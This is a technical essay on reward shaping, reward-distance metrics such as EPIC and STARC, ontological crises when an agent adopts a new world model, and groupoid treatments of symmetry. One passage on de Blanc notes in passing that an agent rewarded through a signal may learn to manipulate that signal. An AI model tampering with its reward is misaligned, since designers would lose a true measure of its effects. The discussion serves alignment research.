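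In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step in which action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The agent's utility for a whole history is the return, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight if it is below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

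Designers often add rewards to guide a learner, but this can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in a paper also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the additions that are always safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over T steps, the additions contribute

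Σ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

to the return, because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay optimal. Without discounting, the result requires a final state that the agent always reaches, with a potential of zero.

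Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition can change the optimal policy in some environment. Their proof allowed for environments where any state might lead directly to any other. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved the same result for a designer who knows that some steps are impossible, such as jumps across a grid, provided the agent might be able to choose among the remaining steps.

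### A loop of three states

Suppose a bicycle travels around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, with a reward of −1 per step. The table compares a bonus of 3 for each of the first two steps with shaping by the potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6.

| Step | Original | With bonus | Shaped, γ = 1 | Shaped, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
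| C to A | −1 | −1 | −7 | −7 |
| Sum | −3 | 3 | −3 | −3.9 |

The bonus turns a loss into a gain, so the agent would circle forever. Shaping without discounting leaves the sum of rewards around the loop at −3, because the loop starts and ends at the same potential. A holonomy is invariant for the same reason. Wallace's argument that loops capture everything invariant about the vector potential also applies to reward functions. If every state can be reached from every other, two reward functions with the same sum around every loop differ only by shaping.

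With discounting, loops lose this special status. If γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 at every state adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to each step, so the original rewards are pure shaping. This makes sense because an agent that can only go around the loop has no choices for its rewards to influence. Shaping still preserves the difference in return between two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. Jenner and colleagues call this difference the "curl" for two-step routes. They show that if the possible steps meet a certain condition, a reward function with zero curl everywhere is pure shaping.

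Jenner and colleagues also compare shaping to a gauge transformation in mechanics that adds a time derivative to the Lagrangian. The reward function corresponds to the Lagrangian and the return to the action. They caution that the analogy is imperfect, because time in reinforcement learning usually moves in discrete steps and outcomes are often random.

Shaping also complicates the test for an invariant utility. Suppose two particles on a line have the reward

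R = −(x2 − x1)² + γx1′ − x1,

where x1′ is the first particle's position after the step. R fails the test, because it changes when we shift a description. But its last two terms are shaping with the potential x1. If the positions stay bounded, the agent makes the same choices as it would with the invariant reward −(x2 − x1)². A designer should therefore look for shaping before rejecting a reward function that varies along an orbit.

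### Redundant for what purpose

Shaping does change expected returns. In the discounted loop, the expected return is −10 from every state under the original rewards, but −10 from A, −13 from B and −16 from C after shaping. Someone who used the shaped returns to decide where the agent should start would choose A for no good reason.

Shaping can also affect how an agent learns. Adding a constant c to the potential adds (γ − 1)c to every reward, which leaves the preferences between policies unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that such a shift can still make shaping more effective, because its effect on exploration depends on the agent's initial values.

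Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function preserve which objects. Besides shaping and scaling, they consider redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, rewards of 3 and −1 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment, ignoring rewards for steps that can never occur.

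| Object | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | none |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | the same shaping, and positive scaling |
| Expected return after each action in each state | redistribution |
| A policy that chooses better actions more often | shaping and redistribution |
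| The set of optimal policies | all of the above, and others |

The third row connects shaping to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Scaling the reward multiplies the utility of every history, and shaping adds a constant to it. The potential can take any value in each state, but only its value at the start affects the return.

The noise in the first two rows helps to identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two histories have similar returns, according to a known formula. The frequency of mistakes then shows how large the differences in return are, whereas comparisons without mistakes give only a ranking. This inference depends heavily on the formula being correct.

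A similar case arises with language models, where developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such comparisons determine the rewards only up to a shift that can differ for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt would not affect the comparisons. It would not affect the trained model either, because the standard training objective makes each response's probability proportional to a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the shift multiplies that factor equally for every response. But such shifts could mislead a developer who uses average rewards to find the prompts that a model handles worst.

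### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers who train a reward model want to know how close it is to the true reward. Subtracting one reward function from the other is a poor measure because shaping can make equivalent functions look very different. Taking the smallest distance between one member of each function's equivalence class also fails, because scaling can shrink every reward function towards zero, so this distance is always zero.

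Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, instead pick a canonical representative of each class before comparing. Their distance, EPIC, replaces R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are independent random states and actions. To see why shaping has no effect, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, and adds

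γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

to the average, so the two cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two representatives over a sample of steps and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by several methods, measured each function's distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on the learned functions. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The returns below are calculated with the true reward, so higher is better.

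| Reward function | EPIC distance | Return in first maze | Return in second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

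For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted good performance in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. Mirage matches the true reward except near a false goal that an agent moving at random rarely visits. When they sampled steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397. The distance therefore depends on which steps the sample covers. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC also performs poorly when the sample misses many of the steps needed to compute the representative.

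Jenner and colleagues propose a different representative, for which the reward flowing out of each state equals the discounted reward flowing in. This condition resembles the Coulomb condition and likewise selects the member of the class with the smallest sum of squares. Because potentials add, there are no Gribov copies, and each class has exactly one such representative. However, a designer must choose how much weight to give each state and step, and different weights can give different representatives.

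### From EPIC to STARC

EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it can compare rewards for steps that never happen. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object that a learned reward is unreliable on steps outside its training data. They propose DARD, which uses the environment's transition probabilities. But Skalse and colleagues show in *STARC* that impossible steps can still affect DARD, and that its replacement for a reward function may not belong to the same class as the original.

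STARC is a family of distances that removes redistribution and scaling as well as shaping. In a fixed environment, exactly these three changes preserve the ranking of all policies. One way to remove shaping and redistribution is to choose a policy, compute its expected return V(s) from each state, and replace the reward with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over possible next states. In the discounted three-state loop, this makes both the original and the shaped rewards zero.

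Two reward functions have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the most an agent could lose by following one reward when the other is true. STARC measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's guarantee measures it relative to the overall size of the reward function, which can be large even when all policies do almost equally well. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since no choice makes any difference if, for example, the next state is always random.

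The choice of representative affects a STARC distance, but any two STARC distances agree up to a constant factor. This problem is milder than the one with U = x1, where changing the gauge could reverse the agent's preferences. All representatives of a reward class give the same ranking of policies, so the gauge affects only the measured distance.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. A different measure of size raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while using an unsuitable measure with EPIC's representatives reduced the correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, a STARC distance ranked four rewards by similarity to the true one in the expected order. But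 the estimated distance to an equivalent reward was 0.90 instead of zero, probably because sampling errors added up.

### When the environment changes

Shaping is harmless in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Other redundancies can hold in one environment and fail in another. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least. They also designed two reward functions for a small grid that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth taking a longer route to avoid a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although the agent's behaviour on the original grid would not distinguish them.

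A much smaller change can stop redistribution from preserving the expected reward. In the coin example, rewards of 1 + k for heads and 1 − k for tails average 1 for any k. If heads becomes 60% likely, the average is 1 + 0.2k, which can be any number, depending on k. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that if a learning method cannot detect redistribution, the learned reward may give any expected reward to each action whose transition probabilities have changed.

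Watching an expert in a second environment can help. If the expert's behaviour there showed that the average was 1.4, k would have to be 2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and gives algorithms for choosing the environments so that the expert needs to give few demonstrations. With only one environment, the ambiguity remains however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a large class of environments, including continuous ones, that demonstrations in a single environment determine the reward only up to shaping and changes to steps that the expert has zero probability of taking.

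If the reward can depend on the next state, observing the expert in more environments cannot reveal the potential, because shaping leaves the expert's behaviour the same in all of them. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is easier to identify, because it can include only the average of γΦ(s′), which changes with the transition probabilities.

Even shaping can change which behaviour is best if the discount factor changes. Suppose a designer shapes the three-state loop for γ = 0.9 and the agent then stops discounting. The total reward per lap is now −3.9 instead of −3, because each step adds a penalty of one tenth of the next state's potential that does not cancel over the lap. An agent choosing between this loop and another with a total reward of −3.5 per lap would switch to the other one, although the original rewards favour staying.

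## Carrying a utility function into a new world model, 2011 to 2026

When an agent replaces its world model, the states change, and its utility function may not apply to the new ones. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011, using "ontology" for the states and objects that a model contains. Changing only the discount factor can alter what the agent does but causes no such crisis, because the reward function still gives a number to every step. Surplus structure makes the crisis worse, because two equally good translations into the new model can then assign value to different things.

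### Ontological crises

De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer work out how well it is doing. In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai describes a robot that collects spare change and whose goals refer to everyday objects. A prankster replaces its model with one based on particle physics, and the utility function crashes because it no longer gets the inputs it requires. Even a precise goal can fail this way. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, considers a program meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond is defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but the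 program still has to find carbon atoms in whatever model it learns.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility depends only on what it perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises a reward that it receives as an input. Similarly, the agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) revises its causal beliefs but treats utility as a variable in its model, which it can reasonably expect to observe after every action. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about the agent's effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

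People's values also seem to concern more than their perceptions. *The Pointers Problem*, another forum post, imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of two worlds, one of which contains a genocide in an obscure country. The person may rank the two sets of pictures equally, yet would prefer the world without the genocide. The post concludes that human values depend on latent variables, which are variables in a model that its user does not directly observe. Developers cannot simply train such values into a system, because a training objective cannot depend directly on variables that are latent for them (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

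*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions whether utility functions should take complete physical configurations of the universe as their inputs. An agent could instead assign values to events such as "the room is warm", without describing them in terms of particles. It would still have to recognise a warm room after switching to a new world model.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's method translates between models with finitely many hidden states. Each model has a matrix Tᵃ for each action a the agent can take, which gives the probabilities of the next state, with one column for each starting state. It also has a matrix A, which gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

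The translation φ takes each new state j to a probability distribution over old states i. The utility of the new state is then the expected utility of the old ones:

U′(j) = Σ φᵢⱼ U(i), with the sum running over every old state i.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that the labels of the states make no difference. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

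The method also looks for a translation ψ in the other direction, and chooses φ and ψ together to minimise

Σₐ [D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The product ψT₀ᵃφ is a prediction made by a detour: translate the new state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. The first term compares this with the new model's own prediction, and the second does the same in reverse. The last two terms compare sensor readings. (They follow de Blanc's description in words, because the printed formula multiplies each by a further matrix of the wrong size.)

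D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), summed over the columns. It is zero if the distributions P and Q are the same, and infinite if something has zero probability under Q but positive probability under P. If one result has probability 1 under P, D is −ln q, where q is the probability of that result under Q.

### A fifth square in the corridor

De Blanc tried the method on the four-square corridor, where the agent has a utility of 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent discovers that the corridor really has five squares. Intuitively, it should still want to stand at the right end.

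A hill-climbing program started from random points, made small changes to φ and ψ, and kept those that improved the score. It found several local optima. The best result of ten runs was as follows.

| New square | Old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants the right end. The middle square splits almost evenly because swapping left and right throughout both models leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't favor either side.

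The translation loses information. Suppose the agent steps right from the new middle square to square 4. Going through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50, so this step adds −ln 0.36, or about 1, to the score. De Blanc remarks that translating a state and then back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the ends, but the new middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time.

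The loss does no harm here because the goal concerns an end. If the old utilities had been 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones would be 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4. An agent that had valued every step equally would now value the first and last steps about twice as much as the two in the middle. Evenly spaced utilities might be closer to what its designer wanted, but the criterion for picking a translation doesn't depend on the utility function. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats such changes of granularity as one broad category within a family of problems that need different methods.

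### Forum objections

In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter argued that choosing and upgrading ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm is premature at best. De Blanc had already conceded that the method was ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he hoped mainly to start a discussion.

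Another commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric (D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) generally differ). Reversing it would give every translation of the corridor a score of infinity, which is a good reason not to do so. The reversed divergence is infinite whenever the translated prediction gives positive probability to something that has zero probability in the model, and this always happens here because four squares cannot reproduce the movements of five exactly. Some symmetric measures stay finite, but de Blanc gives no argument that they would select the same translation.

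The local optima are also a practical difficulty, since an agent's values could depend on where its search happened to start. Running the search more times and keeping the translation with the best score can help, but not when two translations have exactly the same score.

### Tied translations

To illustrate surplus structure in the corridor, suppose each state in both models also includes a flag that is either up or down, never changes, and has no effect on what the agent sees. The agent's old utility is 1 at the right end if the flag is up, 1 at the left end if the flag is down, and 0 otherwise.

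We can extend de Blanc's translation by matching each flag position with the same position in the other model, or with the opposite one. Both versions have the same score. To see why, let σ be the matrix that swaps the flag in the old model. Swapping the flag, taking an action and swapping it back has the same effect as just taking the action, so σT₀ᵃσ = T₀ᵃ. The flag does not affect the sensors, so A₀σ = A₀. If we replace φ by σφ and ψ by ψσ, the detour through the old model becomes ψσT₀ᵃσφ, which equals ψT₀ᵃφ. The other terms stay the same for similar reasons.

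The table shows what an agent does if it is 70% confident that the new flag is up.

| New utility | Right end, up | Right end, down | Left end, up | Left end, down | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags matched | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Flags swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| Average of the two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | to either end |

Gauge fixing keeps whichever translation the search found, so two agents with the same design and beliefs could walk to opposite ends of the corridor. Averaging makes the agent indifferent between the ends, though it still prefers them to the middle. The quotient deletes the flag, leaving the two plain corridors but no single value for either end. Sophistication keeps the flag but treats "up" and "down" as interchangeable names, so the old utility is ill-formed.

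The designer would have to average the utilities after the search, because de Blanc's criterion would not select the average by itself. A translation that mixed the two versions equally would lose the flag's value at every step and give each value a probability of ½. This would add ln 2 to the score for each of the 36 columns of the transition matrices, or about 25 in total.

The result is different if only the old model has a flag. Suppose φ assigns "up" a probability p everywhere, and ψ ignores the flag. The score then contains the terms −8 ln p − 8 ln(1 − p), whose sum is smallest at p = ½, so de Blanc's method automatically averages over the flag's two values.

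The flag also puts two of de Blanc's requirements in conflict. If φ depends only on structure, swapping the old flags cannot change it, so φ must give both flags equal weight. But if the two models are isomorphic, φ is also supposed to be an isomorphism, which matches each new state with exactly one old state, so no φ can meet both requirements. The same conflict arises for any model with a symmetry that moves some of its states. The plain corridor has no such symmetry, because the agent can tell its ends apart and its two actions have different effects.

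### Concepts that are sure to translate

Some concepts can survive a change of model without a search over translations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

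Both agents' latents must satisfy mediation, which means that the two parts of the world are independent once we know the latent. Alice's must also satisfy redundancy, so that she could work out its value from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural", and prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either part of the world as his latent, and Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever he uses.

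Their examples include the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are almost independent apart from the temperature they share. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal. If a quantum model predicts the gas equally well and explains why its chunks agree, the model's variables must approximately determine the temperature, whether or not they include atoms.

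The conditions can hold approximately, with the error measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By contrast, if the flag is equally likely to be up or down, a full bit of uncertainty remains whatever the agent observes, so Bob's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the flag.

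The guarantee does not provide a method for finding the translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* looks for one between the features an AI system represents internally and the features a human evaluator cares about. If a linear map turns the system's features into the evaluator's, and does the same for the evaluator's beliefs about what the system did, the system's features can express anything the evaluator values.

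The evaluator's feedback may still leave the values ambiguous. In the paper's example, a robot hand can press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below and cannot distinguish a scene from its mirror image. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for pressing in one scene and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. The evaluator considers the two scenes equally likely, so this function contributes zero to every judgement, and we cannot tell from the feedback whether it is part of the evaluator's values. The ambiguity disappears if we assume from the start that rewards are the same for mirror images and rotations, but, as with the flag, this assumption has to come from outside the data.

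### When the value seems to be about the flag

Sometimes the new model lacks the very thing the agent seemed to care about. LessWrong's wiki gives the example of people who lose their faith in God and find that goals based on it no longer make sense. A similar problem arose for expansionism when physics no longer had the standard of rest on which its distances depended.

One response is to give up the value because it rested on an error. An agent that cared about the flag would then care about nothing in the corridor and would have no reason to regret this.

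In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because heat is not a basic part of the universe, or they could conclude that warmth is made of moving particles and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response.

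Yudkowsky treats explicit theories differently from the feelings behind them. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that this fluid made warmth good. Looking for the closest thing to caloric might lead them to value electricity. It seems better to start again from the original feeling about warmth.

Yudkowsky admits that consistency does not determine whether to rescue a value. Someone who has stopped valuing warmth and someone who values moving particles are both consistent, and neither has a reason to adopt the other's values. The argument for rescue is meant for people who are still undecided.

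The flag can be rescued only if the designer included it to stand for something. Suppose "up" was meant to record that the charging point is at the right end, but the old model left out the charger's effects on the agent. If the new model includes the charger, the utility can become "stand at the end with the charger", which is invariant and which the agent can check. This rescue relies on the designer's memory of what the flag was for, because the agent has only the utility function and no earlier feeling to go back to.

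Wei Dai doubted that a good translation always exists. Our everyday models divide the world into ourselves, other people and mere matter, and selfish people give special treatment to whatever is labeled as the self in their model, but physics has no such label. Many people would reject an arbitrary way of carrying the label over, so a translation would need some principle behind it. Dai suggested that there might be no principled translation, because our models evolved haphazardly. On this view, a tie between translations shows that the value was never settled, and further thought may not settle it. Yudkowsky's article allows for milder cases. People who valued both the heat of a fire and the "heat" of a chili pepper would have to decide whether to value two physical properties or one.

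An agent could also use the new model for prediction and keep the old one for evaluation. Dai thought people mostly do this already, since they consult physics when it helps them predict something and never have to decide which arrangements of particles count as pain. In the flag example, this gives a definite but poor answer. If the agent was 70% confident that the old flag was up, it will go to the right end forever, because no observation can change that confidence.

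Dai expected the habit to fail in a future where people can have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. If a selfish agent's new model contains two exact copies of it in identical surroundings, the old label "self" fits both equally well, so the translations tie again.

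## Keeping the maps between descriptions: groupoids, 2001 to today

When a model has a symmetry, two translations of a utility function can be equally good. The quotient merges the states that the symmetry exchanges and discards the symmetry itself. A groupoid keeps the symmetry because it contains the transformations as well as the descriptions. It allows no numerical utilities that the quotient doesn't, but it can change the probabilities an agent assigns to different situations. It can also let the agent work out the value of a whole from its parts when the quotient does not.

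### A corridor with two cells

Suppose a corridor has two cells, each either empty (0) or occupied (1), and "left" and "right" are only labels. The model has four states: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Reflection, which swaps the two numbers, is redundant, so there are three orbits: both cells empty, one occupied and both occupied.

A category consists of objects and maps between them. If one map ends where another begins, we can combine them into a single map. Each object also has an identity map that does nothing. A groupoid is a category in which every map can be undone. The corridor's groupoid has the four states as objects and eight maps. Four are identities, and the other four are reflections, which take (0, 1) to (1, 0), (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0, 0) and (1, 1) to themselves.

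Baez and Dolan (2000), in *From Finite Sets to Feynman Diagrams*, an essay for a 2001 collection, call such a groupoid a "weak quotient". The ordinary quotient has one point for each orbit and only identity maps. Baez and Dolan compare taking the ordinary quotient to "forgetting which road we took from x to y". In their parable, shepherds once compared two herds by matching the sheep one by one. Counting was quicker, but equal counts do not show which sheep goes with which. In the corridor, the ordinary quotient omits the reflections that connect (0, 1) and (1, 0) and those that take (0, 0) and (1, 1) to themselves, so it does not show that the last two states are symmetric.

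### Why the maps add no new utilities

A functor sends the objects of one category to objects of another, and maps to maps, preserving identities and compositions of maps. We can treat a utility as a functor by making the real numbers into a category whose only maps are identities, since different numbers, such as 3 and 7, are never descriptions of the same number.

If g is a map from state x to state y, a functor U must send g to a map from U(x) to U(y). Such a map exists only if U(x) = U(y), so U is constant on each orbit. Conversely, any function that is constant on orbits becomes a functor in exactly one way, by sending every map to an identity. The utilities that respect every map in the groupoid are therefore exactly the functions on the quotient. The reflection of (1, 1) adds no constraint, because it requires only that U(1, 1) equal itself.

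Adding maps between the numbers would not help. If we added a map from each number to every larger one, g would require U(x) ≤ U(y). But the inverse of g would require U(y) ≤ U(x), so U(x) and U(y) would still be equal.

The maps can still help a designer write down a utility. An agent that likes symmetry might assign 1 to every state with a self-map other than the identity, and 0 to the rest. This utility is a function on the three orbits, but a designer with only three bare points could not tell which should get 1.

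### Counting situations

An agent that is unsure which situation it is in needs weights as well as utilities. Baez and Dolan define the cardinality of a groupoid by choosing one object x from each orbit and adding up the reciprocals of the numbers of self-maps:

|C| = Σ 1/|aut(x)|,

where aut(x) is the set of maps from x to itself. They illustrate this by folding a row of five points in half. The middle point lands on itself and counts as half a point, so the total is 2½, which is 5 divided by 2. The corridor's total is 2, or four states divided by two transformations.

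| Situation | Descriptions | Self-maps of each | Groupoid weight | Probability | Probability if all orbits are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 1 | 2 | ½ | ¼ | ⅓ |
| One occupied | 2 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ⅓ |
| Both occupied | 1 | 2 | ½ | ¼ | ⅓ |

If an agent's utility is 1 when exactly one cell is occupied and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is ½ with groupoid weights and ⅓ with equal weights on the orbits.

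Here the groupoid weights match equal weights on the four descriptions, but they depend less on how the model is written. Suppose a programmer stores "both occupied" in two file formats and includes a reversible map between them. There are now five descriptions, so equal weights would lower the expected utility to 2/5. The groupoid weights do not change, because each copy still has two self-maps and we count only one copy.

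The right weights depend on how the states arise. If a coin toss determines whether each cell is filled, exactly one cell is occupied half the time, as the groupoid weights imply. But two photons shared between two modes of equal energy have the same three kinds of arrangement, and in thermal equilibrium each has a probability of ⅓. A designer cannot use the mathematics of groupoids to determine which case applies.

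Groupoid weights can also give probabilities where equal weights cannot. Suppose an agent knows only that there is some finite number n of interchangeable objects. Because n has infinitely many possible values, equal weights cannot add up to 1. A set of n objects has n! self-maps, one for each way of rearranging it, so its groupoid weight is 1/n!. These weights add up to e, or about 2.72, so the probability of n objects is 1/(e·n!). An agent whose utility is the number of objects then has an expected utility of 1. *Groupoidification Made Easy* (2008) remarks that such factors of n!, which people often regard as a convention, arise naturally from groupoid cardinality.

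### Gluing patches together

*Differential cohomology in a cohesive infinity-topos* (2013) states that it is wrong to replace gauge fields with their equivalence classes, because some properties depend on self-maps. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, argue against this replacement because physicists need the gauge maps to assemble a global field from local patches. To glue two patches, we choose a potential on each and a gauge map that takes one potential to the other where the patches overlap. *Homotopy colimits and global observables in Abelian gauge theory* (2015) also holds that equivalence classes alone cannot describe this gluing.

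Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole. They cover a sphere around it with two patches, one that omits the south pole and one that omits the north pole, and define a potential on each. If the only maps between potentials were identities, the two potentials would have to match exactly where the patches overlap. They would then form one potential for the whole sphere, and by Stokes' theorem the total magnetic flux through the sphere would be zero. A gauge map allows the potentials to differ on the overlap. The phase it assigns must return to its starting value after one trip around the equator, so the phase turns through a whole number n of circles, and n is the monopole's charge in suitable units.

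They also argue that one map between each pair of equivalent potentials would not be enough, because it would allow only one value of n. The monopole does not support this very well. The difference between the two potentials determines how fast the phase turns, and therefore n, so the available maps differ only by a constant phase.

Constant phases do matter for the ring around a shielded solenoid. Cover the ring with a left half and a right half that overlap in two separate places, P and Q. The magnetic field is zero, so we can choose a gauge on each half in which the potential is zero too. A gauge map from the zero potential to itself is a constant phase, but the constant can be α at P and β at Q. Carry the hand of a dial from P through the left half to Q. It does not turn on the way, and crossing to the right half adds β. The hand does not turn on the way back to P either, and crossing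 to the left half there subtracts α. The phase around the ring is therefore

β − α.

If we move the marks on all the left half's dials by the same angle, α and β change equally and the phase stays the same.

An agent that wants a phase factor of −1 is satisfied if α = 0 and β is half a turn, but not if both are zero. The potential on each half is zero in both cases, so only the gluing maps differ. If we allowed only one map from the zero potential to itself, α and β would both be zero and the agent could never be satisfied, whatever the flux in the solenoid. *Notes on a few quasilocal properties of Yang-Mills theory* (2019) reaches the same result by gluing intervals into a circle. The gluing has no unique solution, and the remaining freedom is the Aharonov–Bohm phase.

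Assembling a field from patches of spacetime is easier than assembling its observables, the quantities we can measure. *Higher Structures in Algebraic Quantum Field Theory* (Benini and Schenkel, 2019) reports that the most desirable rule for building a spacetime's observables from those of its patches fails even for the simplest theories without interactions. A designer should therefore not assume that utilities for the patches, even together with the gluing maps, determine a utility for the whole.

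### Values that change with the description

A functor can also assign each description a value that changes with the description, making the value covariant instead of invariant. In the corridor, v could be 1 if only the left cell is occupied and −1 if only the right one is, with reflection reversing its sign. The symmetric states must then have v = 0, because reflection maps each of them to itself, which requires v = −v.

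The agent cannot use v as a utility, because the situation with one occupied cell would be better than (0, 0) in one description and worse in the other. But two covariant values can combine into an invariant one, as z and the marker m did in the square-root example. If m is now 1 when a charger is in the left cell and −1 when it is in the right, the product vm is invariant. It equals 1 when the only occupied cell is the one with the charger.

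Covariant values also work for the two halves of the ring, where invariant values are not enough. One choice is the phase from P to Q through each half. If these phases are 0.3 and 0.8 of a turn, they differ by half a turn and the phase factor is −1. Another gauge might give 0.4 and 0.9, with the same difference.

*Lecture Notes on Generalized Symmetries and Applications* (2023) describes the general case, in which holonomy is a functor from paths to elements of a group. Joining two paths corresponds to combining their group elements.

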